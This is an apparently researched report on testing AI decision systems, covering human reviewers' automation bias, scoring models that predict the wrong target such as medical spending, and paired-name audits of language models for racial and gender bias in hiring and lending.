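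Time pressure then makes the score hard for the recruiter to question. Checking it means comparing the résumé with the job requirements and perhaps looking up an unfamiliar qualification, whereas accepting it takes one click. With sixty applications to finish before lunch, the recruiter may check only the scores that look odd. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

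Even a recruiter with plenty of time may have no information the software didn't have. If the software scored the same résumé the recruiter is reading, and that résumé leaves out the applicant's best work, neither can take that work into account. A recruiter who handles one application at a time also can't see that the software gives low scores to everyone from a particular neighbourhood, because that pattern shows up only when many applications are compared.

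The file usually records the rejection but not what the recruiter thought before seeing the score. If a recruiter would have interviewed the applicant but deferred to the score, the file doesn't show the disagreement. The employer then counts the case as agreement, the developer never hears about a possible error, and the recruiter gets no feedback.

Reviewers may get worse at catching errors over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight depends on. For example, a recruiter who has spent two years approving AI scores has had little practice in judging résumés without them.

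### When reviewers overrule the software

Reviewers who do disagree with a recommendation may be wrong. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers make exceptions to the test's recommendations. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Roy and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to think carefully about who may make exceptions.

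If the managers had mostly been using knowledge that the test lacked, such as how an applicant came across in an interview, their exceptions should have led to better hires. The result suggests that they were often mistaken or biased, and it is evidence against assuming that an override corrects an error. It is not conclusive, because managers chose when to make exceptions, and those who made many may have differed in other ways. How long someone stays is also an imperfect measure of whether they were a good hire.

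*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues that compared physicians, AI and the two together more directly. Fifty physicians were given up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

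The physicians therefore had access to better answers than their own but gained little from them. At least for this task, that is a problem for a rule that always prefers human review. However, the task favoured the model because someone had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a physician's work.

More recent trials show that AI can help people a great deal when it is right. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Of the students with the model, 85.3% correctly diagnosed a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare blood vessel disease, while none of the others did. But a student who copied the model's answers would also have done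 well, so these figures don't show that the students would have caught its mistakes. In a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them worse than no advice.

In hiring, *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments on early-career technical jobs. Finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The reports contained information the résumés lacked, so the improvement may have come from the extra interview rather than from combining human and AI judgment.

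### Fifty errors in a thousand cases

Whether review reduces errors depends on two rates: how often reviewers catch the AI's errors, and how often they reverse its correct outputs. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct outputs:

- **Errors removed:** 30% of 50 = 15
- **Errors added:** 2% of 950 = 19
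- **Errors after review:** 50 − 15 + 19 = 54

The reviewers accepted 98% of the AI's correct outputs, but their review still increased the total number of errors by four. They wrongly reversed the other 2%, and because most outputs were correct, these reversals outnumbered the errors they caught. At that reversal rate, they would have to catch more than 38% of the AI's errors to reduce the total.

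The same reviewers would be valuable with a worse system and harmful with a better one:

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10 | 3 | about 20 | about 27 |

Human review reduces the number of errors only when reviewers catch more errors than they introduce by reversing correct outputs. If the AI's error rate is *e*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and wrongly reverse a share *r* of its correct outputs, then *c* × *e* must be greater than *r* × (1 − *e*).

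The radiologists in Dratsch's study gave incorrect ratings to about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right, much worse than 2%. At that rate, reviewers would add 190 errors to the 1,000 cases. The comparison is rough, because a radiologist choosing among several categories can go wrong more easily than a reviewer who only approves or rejects.

The count also gives every error equal weight. If each error caught is a missed cancer and each error added is an unnecessary second scan, most patients would accept 19 extra scans to find 15 cancers. In hiring, the AI's 50 errors might all fall on applicants who took time off to raise children, while the 19 that reviewers add fall on applicants at random. An employer might reasonably prefer the 54 errors with review to the 50 without it, because fewer would follow a pattern of discrimination.

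An employer normally knows that reviewers overruled the software 34 times, but not that 19 of those overrides were mistakes. Colorado counts inconsistent decisions as evidence of real review, but they don't show that the review was accurate. To measure accuracy, the employer would have to give reviewers cases whose right answers it already knows, including some that the software gets wrong.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

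Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that allow agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this job. Green concludes that the condition gives little protection, but makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the developer shift blame to the employee who approved the output.

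Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. In a Brookings article, Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that existing rules requiring a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions do not address the influence of biased AI on that human.

Weak human review can still be better than none, but only when reviewers remove more harm than they add, as they do with the system that makes 200 errors. If an employer responded to Green by removing its recruiters, the flawed screener would go on rejecting people with no check. The case for keeping weak review doesn't rebut Green's main proposal, which is to examine the algorithm first.

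Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Wilson and colleagues mention accountability, flexibility in different social contexts, and reasoning that people can challenge. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons and point out what the recruiter missed. But this benefit also depends on independent judgment. The analysts in the Anthropic study gave reasons that sounded like their own but often came from the agent, so a challenge to those reasons would not have reached the source of the decision.

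Mitchell and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis but attribute the problem partly to design. They write that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", and that developers and deployers leave almost all the work to users without giving them the means to do it. They propose building systems and workplace procedures that support critical judgment and keep people's skills from fading. The proposal is reasonable, but a deployer can't rely on a particular design as a safeguard until someone shows that it works.

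Green's objection is strongest if the restriction lets an employer use an untested screener indefinitely, as long as a recruiter approves each rejection. The employer would then have little reason to pay for tests. Human review is easier to defend as a temporary measure, but only if the deployer tests the reviewers as well as the model.

### Features of review that help

The best direct evidence is for warnings about the particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language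 models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which half was responsible for the result. Three models trained on similar text may share an implicit assumption and all approve the same mistake, so the traffic light is likely to be better at flagging one model's error than a bias most models share.

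Explanations help in some settings. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians corrected more of a model's errors when it explained its reasoning. But explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* they can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An employer or hospital should therefore test explanations on cases where the software is wrong before counting them as a safeguard.

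Relevant experience helped the radiologists but made no clear difference in Wilson's résumé experiment or among the analysts. The evidence for bias training is weak. When Wilson's participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés, their choices moved about 13% away from common stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

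Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or present the best case for each option. Both address anchoring, but their trial tested neither. Forming a view first may not be enough, since analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. If reviewers wrote down their decisions before seeing the software's output, there would at least be a record of each switch. A deployer could use those records to check whether its reviewers change their minds more often when the software is right or when it is wrong.

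## Testing whether the model predicts the right thing

Tests of a model's assumptions should start with the outcome it predicts. Developers usually measure a scoring model's accuracy against the recorded outcome they trained it to predict, so a model that predicts the wrong thing can pass those tests and still rank people wrongly.

One reason a model can predict the wrong thing is proxy error, when the record measures something other than the target, such as spending instead of illness. The other is decision dependency, when past decisions changed the recorded outcomes. For example, a patient who recovered because of extra care can look the same in the data as a patient who was never in danger.

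### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Many US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

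The software gave each patient a risk score using a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Nobody asked doctors to consider the rest, so for those patients a low score was close to an unsupervised refusal.

The software's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict total medical spending in the following year. The researchers could see this because they had the software's inputs, scores and label, which outside testers rarely get. They also had the patients' health records, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score on both spending and illness:

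| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had worse results on measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. An auditor who checked only spending would have found almost no racial bias.

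The two comparisons give different results because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care costs an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. The researchers point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Software that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that difference.

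To measure the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model achieved this figure, but the researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. These are the results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

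| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group but missed some expensive patients. The software's developer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million people and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with spending, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

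The hospital's doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2%.

The developer had reasons for originally choosing to predict costs. The programme was partly meant to save money, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms also rated them on how well they predicted costs. A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because a condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, and even perfect predictions of illness would not show whether this was true.

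### How to find a bad proxy

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues worked with dozens of organisations and found that predicting the wrong target was the most common cause of bias (*Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, 2021). They warn that no basic automated check will reveal this error. Someone has to write down what the software should predict, find out what it actually predicts, and compare the two.

Even finding out what the model predicts can take some work. In the playbook's imagined example, a hospital team says its "risk engine" predicts risk. The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that "risk" means a year's medical costs.

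Software can help choose a label once people have thought of alternatives. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible labels using small samples. Its developers tried it on the spending case with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and found that it could pick out the less biased label, though they had supplied the three labels it compared.

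Strange predictors can be another sign that a model is predicting the wrong thing. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, one stroke model relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes but are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. Such a model may work worse for people who rarely see a doctor.

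*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests that developers imagine an oracle that could answer any question about the future, to help them state what the model should predict. A child welfare agency would ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency's records don't contain the answer, but they show whether someone reported the family again within six months. People can report a family where no harm has occurred, or fail to report one where it has. They also report poor families and families of colour more often, whatever the real danger.

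A tester can check a proxy like this against a measure from another source. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers found that a score trained to predict a child's removal from home also identified children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. This is useful evidence because doctors, not the agency, record the injuries. Comparing arrests with convictions would be a weaker test of whether either measures crime, because both depend partly on whom the police choose to stop.

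### When past decisions changed the outcome

A model can predict the right outcome and still mislead. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients so aggressively that their risk of death fell below that of the general population. But a hospital that used the model to allocate beds would have given them low priority and might have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

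The same problem affects a child welfare agency that wants to offer services to the families at greatest risk. Four symbols help to describe it:

- **X** is what the agency knows about a family before it decides, such as the child's age and any earlier reports.
- **T** is the past decision: 1 if the family received services and 0 if it did not.
- **Y** is the recorded outcome: 1 if someone reported the family again within six months and 0 if nobody did.
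- **Y(0)** is the outcome the family would have had without services.

E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome for families with the same X, some of whom received services. E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome those families would have had if none had received services. To find the families who most need help, the agency should use E[Y(0) | X], but a model trained on all its records estimates E[Y | X].

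Suppose the agency has records for two groups of 1,000 families:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with services | 800 | 100 |
| New reports among them | 80 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Families without services | 200 | 900 |
| New reports among them | 80 (40%) | 180 (20%) |
| New reports among all 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 190 (19%) |

A model trained on all the records puts the risk at 16% for group A and 19% for group B. Without services, the risk is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. The model ranks the groups in the wrong order because the agency had already helped most of group A.

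An ordinary accuracy test would miss this, because predictions of 16% and 19% would match the records the developer had set aside for testing. More data would make these misleading figures more precise without correcting them.

Suppose the agency can help 1,000 families next year, and services reduce the rate of new reports to 10% in either group. If it follows the model and helps group B, it can expect 100 new reports from group B and 400 from group A, or 500 in total. If it helps group A instead, it can expect 100 from group A and 200 from group B, or 300 in total, which is 200 fewer than if it follows the model.

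### Estimating the risk without services

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the 800 families in group A if they had not received services. The 40% figure comes from the other 200, and using it for the whole group requires three assumptions:

1. **Consistency:** for a family that received no services, the recorded outcome is the outcome without services, so Y = Y(0) when T = 0. This also requires that helping one family does not change another's outcome.
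2. **No unmeasured confounding:** among families with the same X, the agency's past decision was unrelated to Y(0). In other words, the agency did not choose families using relevant information that is missing from X.
3. **Overlap:** for every X that the model will score, some families went without services.

Together, these give the result in two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0]

E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

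The first step holds because, with no unmeasured confounding, families without services are representative of all families with the same X. Overlap ensures that there are some families without services at every value of X. Consistency allows the second step, which replaces Y(0) with the recorded outcome. The developer can therefore train the model on just the families that received no services and then use it to score all families.

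A tester can check overlap by counting families, but cannot tell from the records whether there was unmeasured confounding. Suppose caseworkers gave services to the 800 families partly because callers said something alarming that nobody wrote down. If 60% of those families would have had a new report without services, the true risk for group A would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

Without the second assumption, the records only narrow group A's risk to between 8% and 88%, because anywhere from none to all of the 800 families could have had new reports without services. For group B, where only 100 outcomes are missing, the range is 18% to 28%.

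A tester can still calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision. If group B's risk is 20%, group A would be safer only if the 800 families who received services would have had a risk below 15% without them, compared with 40% for the 200 families the agency left out. The agency would have had to give most of its help to the safer families. That is possible but unlikely, so group A is probably at greater risk, though its exact risk is uncertain.

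### Evidence from a child welfare hotline

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied the problem using more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on those the county had not investigated. Both predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months.

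The model trained on all calls predicted the recorded outcomes better, but the two models performed about equally on uninvestigated calls alone. The researchers then estimated what would have happened in every case without an investigation. Their method combines a model of the outcomes with a model of which calls the county investigated, and it still works if one of those models is wrong. Against these estimates, the model trained on uninvestigated calls did better, and the model trained on all calls underestimated the risk.

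They also compared the models with caseworkers' later decisions. The county investigated about half of all calls. If it had used the model trained on all calls to choose that half, it would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases in which it later placed a child outside the home. The other model would have screened out 27% of them. This check assumes caseworkers are reasonably good at recognising danger, but it does not depend on the estimated outcomes.

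Past decisions can distort fairness audits too. In an example from the paper, a school tutors boys who are likely to fail an exam, but not girls, and everyone who gets tutoring passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed with help. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is biased against boys.

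### Whether language models notice the problem

A developer who asks a language model to build a scoring model may let the language model choose the target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026), Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested whether language models would account for decision dependency. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and job training. In each setting, the right target was the outcome without the intervention.

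Each prompt described the data and included ten sample rows. The researchers wrote seven versions of the prompt with different amounts of guidance and sent each version to each model 30 times for every dataset. They used another language model to grade the code. On this measure, its grades matched one researcher's for 104 of the 105 responses in the main check of newer models.

The table shows how often the code used the right outcome as its target with three of the seven versions. "Older" means the six models tested in August 2026, and "newer" means the five tested in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

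| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the decision and its possible effects | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the decision and its possible effects | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
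| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models needed only a description in ordinary language, but that description included the possibility that the intervention might affect the outcome. Whoever wrote it would already have noticed the problem. Developers who have not noticed it are more likely to get the results in the first two rows. The high score for job training may also be misleading, because the data come from a famous study that the models may have learned about in training.

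The newer models often explained the problem in prose but did not fix it in the code. When they had no guidance, this happened in 57% of their child welfare responses, 40% in health care and 14% in job training. Many of these responses, including all 21 in job training, warned that the code did not predict what would happen without the intervention. A developer who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

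Correct code also came with little explanation of when it would be valid. When the prompt told models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named at least one of the assumptions this requires. Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. In a follow-up, Zhang and Coston asked the older models for their confidence as a percentage, and 331 of 1,260 responses were "N/A", meaning the code did not try to address the problem. When asked about the same code with a list of categories, those models chose a level of confidence instead.

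The study did not test whether language models notice a bad proxy. Its health care task used spending as the outcome, so even code that counted as correct would repeat the error Obermeyer and colleagues found, which was using spending to measure need. Ignoring past decisions would probably have changed most predictions very little, because fewer than 1% of the patients in that task had enrolled in the care programme. Using spending to measure need could affect many more predictions.

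The researchers also did not run the code, test whether the models detected differences between the people in the data and the people to be scored, or measure whether developers were misled. Each model received one message, so the results do not show how well an agent would do if it could explore the data and revise its work.

### What the tester should demand in writing

Yes-or-no checklists are a poor way to find these errors. One question on the bias evaluation checklist that describes the stroke model is whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy" for patients' health outcomes or needs, and a hospital that trusted spending data could have answered yes. Coston and colleagues warn that such checklists can also encourage people to assume that the model will be used. They propose open questions about whether a model is suitable at all.

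Before a deployer reduces human review, the tester should get written answers on four subjects:

1. **Target.** What decision will the model inform, and what would an ideal model predict? The answer should specify the outcome, the period and what happens to the person in the meantime, such as "harm within a year if the agency does nothing". It should also say whether the aim is to find the people at greatest risk or those who would benefit most.
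2. **Proxy.** Which column in the data does the model predict, and for whom is it most likely to differ from the target? The developer should compare people with the same score on a measure from another source. For the health algorithm, the comparison of chronic conditions would have exposed the error.
3. **Past decisions.** Which earlier decisions could have changed the recorded outcomes, and how did the developer account for them? The answer should identify the records used for training and count the people without the intervention at each level of risk. It should also say what unrecorded information may have influenced those decisions, and how strong its effect would have to be to change the ranking.
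4. **Population.** Where and when did the developer collect the data, whom do they leave out, and whom will the model score? Lenders, for example, do not know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Equal error rates within the data are not enough, because they can hide unequal ones elsewhere. In data on police stops in New York, researchers found large differences in error rates across all residents even when there were none among the people whom police had stopped.

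## Testing whether a name, race or sex changes the decision

An accurate model may still give weight to something it should ignore, such as an applicant's name. A paired-input test checks for this by submitting the same case twice with one trait changed and comparing the outputs. Researchers have run many such tests on language models, and their results conflict, partly because they questioned the models in different ways.

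### From employers to language models

Economists developed the method to study employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or white names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes both experiments and repeats the design with a language model in the employer's place. The method suits a model well because it can evaluate the two versions of a résumé in separate sessions, with no memory of the first during the second.

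The tester writes complete fictitious cases, called profiles, and then makes copies that differ in one cue. Gao and colleagues created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should be invited to a phone interview.

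The tester also has to account for randomness, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and at temperature 0 the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Suppose a model would say yes to one version of a résumé 52% of the time and to the other 48% of the time. At temperature 0 it would consistently accept the first and reject the second, which exaggerates the difference. If the figures were 70% and 60%, it would accept both, and the difference would disappear. *Instability Floors* (2026), on AI agents in medicine, therefore recommends testing at the temperature the deployed system uses, and reporting each difference alongside the variation between repeated runs of identical prompts.

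The tester then estimates the effect. With yes-or-no answers, only the pairs that received different answers carry information. The oldest model Gao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce so uneven a split:

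(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A chi-squared statistic above 3.84, with one degree of freedom, is statistically significant at the 5% level. When the model gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often divide the average gap by the spread of the scores to get a standardised effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that this can mislead, because some models give almost the same score every time. If the spread is only half a point, a one-point gap on a 100-point scale becomes a standardised effect of 2, which would normally count as very large.

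Finally, the tester corrects for the number of comparisons. With 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. Gao and colleagues made 14 comparisons by race, so they also applied a stricter threshold of 0.36%, and two results that were significant at 5% did not meet it. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 cases of disparity in everyday decisions by AI agents playing people from different groups. The researchers set out to find such cases, rewrote scenarios that showed no disparity, and did not correct for the repeated attempts. They point out that their method can't show how common such cases are.

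### Anthropic's 70 decisions

Anthropic's 2023 study applied the method to decisions beyond hiring. A language model proposed 96 decision topics, and the researchers kept 70, including mortgages, parole and organ transplants. They meant "yes" to be the good outcome for the person in every case. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial groups with the 70 questions gave 9,450 prompts. In another version, the researchers used names to imply race and gender instead of stating them.

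To measure the effect of each trait, the researchers converted the model's probability of answering yes, *p*, into log odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and fitted this regression:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y is the log odds, Xβ contains the average effects of age, gender and race, Zu allows those effects to differ between the 70 questions, and ε is what remains unexplained. Each effect in β is a "discrimination score" relative to a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of +1 raises a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

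The model, Claude 2.0, favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when names indicated race instead of explicit labels, and the effect for Black-associated names was not statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. For example, emotional language made the effects larger.

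Two additions to the prompt worked especially well. One stated that discrimination is illegal, and the other instructed the model to decide as if it had not seen the person's protected characteristics. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%, and the decisions still correlated at about 92% with the original ones. But Anthropic wrote that a good result on this test would not be enough to justify using a model for high-risk decisions.

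*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found mistakes in two of the scenarios, where "yes" was bad for the person because it meant blocking their calls or suspending their account. Anthropic had shown only 29 of the 70 scenarios to human raters. Two errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but the analysis would have counted harsh treatment as favour in those scenarios.

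### Why later studies disagree

Some later studies also found that models favoured women and minorities. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a slight preference for women and candidates who were not white, and suspected that developers' attempts to correct bias had caused it.

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked models for advice about named people, for instance in negotiations over a car. Across 42 prompt templates, the advice was worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for those associated with Black women. University of Washington researchers found that three models for ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Those were embedding models, which match documents by converting text into numbers, so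 they may not behave like a chatbot asked for a decision.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, found both patterns in one experiment. They asked five models to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, gives details for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

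| Compared with white men | Score out of 100 | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

A test that compared only Black and white candidates would have missed most of this, because the higher scores of Black women largely offset the lower scores of Black men. In the paper's 2024 preprint, the overall gap between Black and white candidates was just 0.07 points.

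Newer models might behave differently from older ones. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates, while each model from 2024 or later either showed no significant difference or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 percentage points. But a model's age can't explain every conflict between studies. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when it scored résumés, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.92 percentage points when it answered yes or no. The two teams gave the model different tasks and may also have used different versions of it.

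The result of a test can also depend on whether the model judges candidates singly or in pairs. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on pairs of CVs, swapping the male and female names between them. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated each CV separately, the gap between men and women was negligible. One possible reason is that a model can give two similar candidates the same rating, but when it must choose one, even a very weak preference can decide the result.

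In January 2026, Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* extended the paired design to 20 models and a wider range of decisions. The models chose women 56.4% of the time for good outcomes, such as a promotion or a loan, and 48.7% of the time for bad ones, such as a layoff or an eviction. Removing the explicit gender field but leaving the names lowered the rate for good outcomes to 54.1%. Differences by ethnicity were extremely small. For good outcomes, the models picked the first candidate 57.2% of the time, so the order of the candidates had about as much effect as their sex.

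Lukk (2026) argued in *FairFund-Bench* that the format of a test could account for much of the disagreement. Lukk gave the same 14 models fictitious requests for financial aid in different formats. When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than white claimants and showed no clear difference between Black and white claimants.

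Lukk also found that tests can miss differences when the comparison is obvious. Nearly all the models split $10,000 equally among identical requests under different names. When the requests told different stories, which made the comparison of names less obvious, the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

### The same applications in three formats

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which have open weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they combined each of 12 profiles without names, such as résumés or credit files, with 40 names of men and women from four racial groups, five for each combination of race and sex.

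The models rated the priority of these applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions (to shortlist, approve credit or escalate to urgent care), or ranked four applications at a time, with ties allowed. In the transparent rankings, the same application appeared under four names. In the disguised rankings, the four applications differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that every racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

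The main test, fixed before data collection, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), so there was no sign of the reversal. There were also 36 planned comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats, and none was statistically significant after correction.

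The ratings in hiring and lending came closest to showing an effect. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half the advantage Lukk had found. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this could be a small but real advantage. In an exploratory follow-up on hiring, they let two of the models reason before answering, and the advantage those models gave Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

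The position of an application had a clearer effect. An applicant listed first gained 0.11 ranks (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) found that order usually had a stronger effect than gender in three older models, and that it could make a model pick a candidate it otherwise rated lower. The models tended to favour the first résumé when the résumés were strong and a later one when they were weak. An employer that feeds in applications by time of arrival could therefore give some applicants an advantage without anyone having approved it.

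### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A test can find no significant difference because there is none, or because the test is too small to detect one. The detection floor, the smallest effect the test could reliably have found, helps distinguish these two cases. Researchers commonly set it at 2.8 times the standard error, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does. An effect of that size has an 80% chance of producing a significant result at the 5% level.

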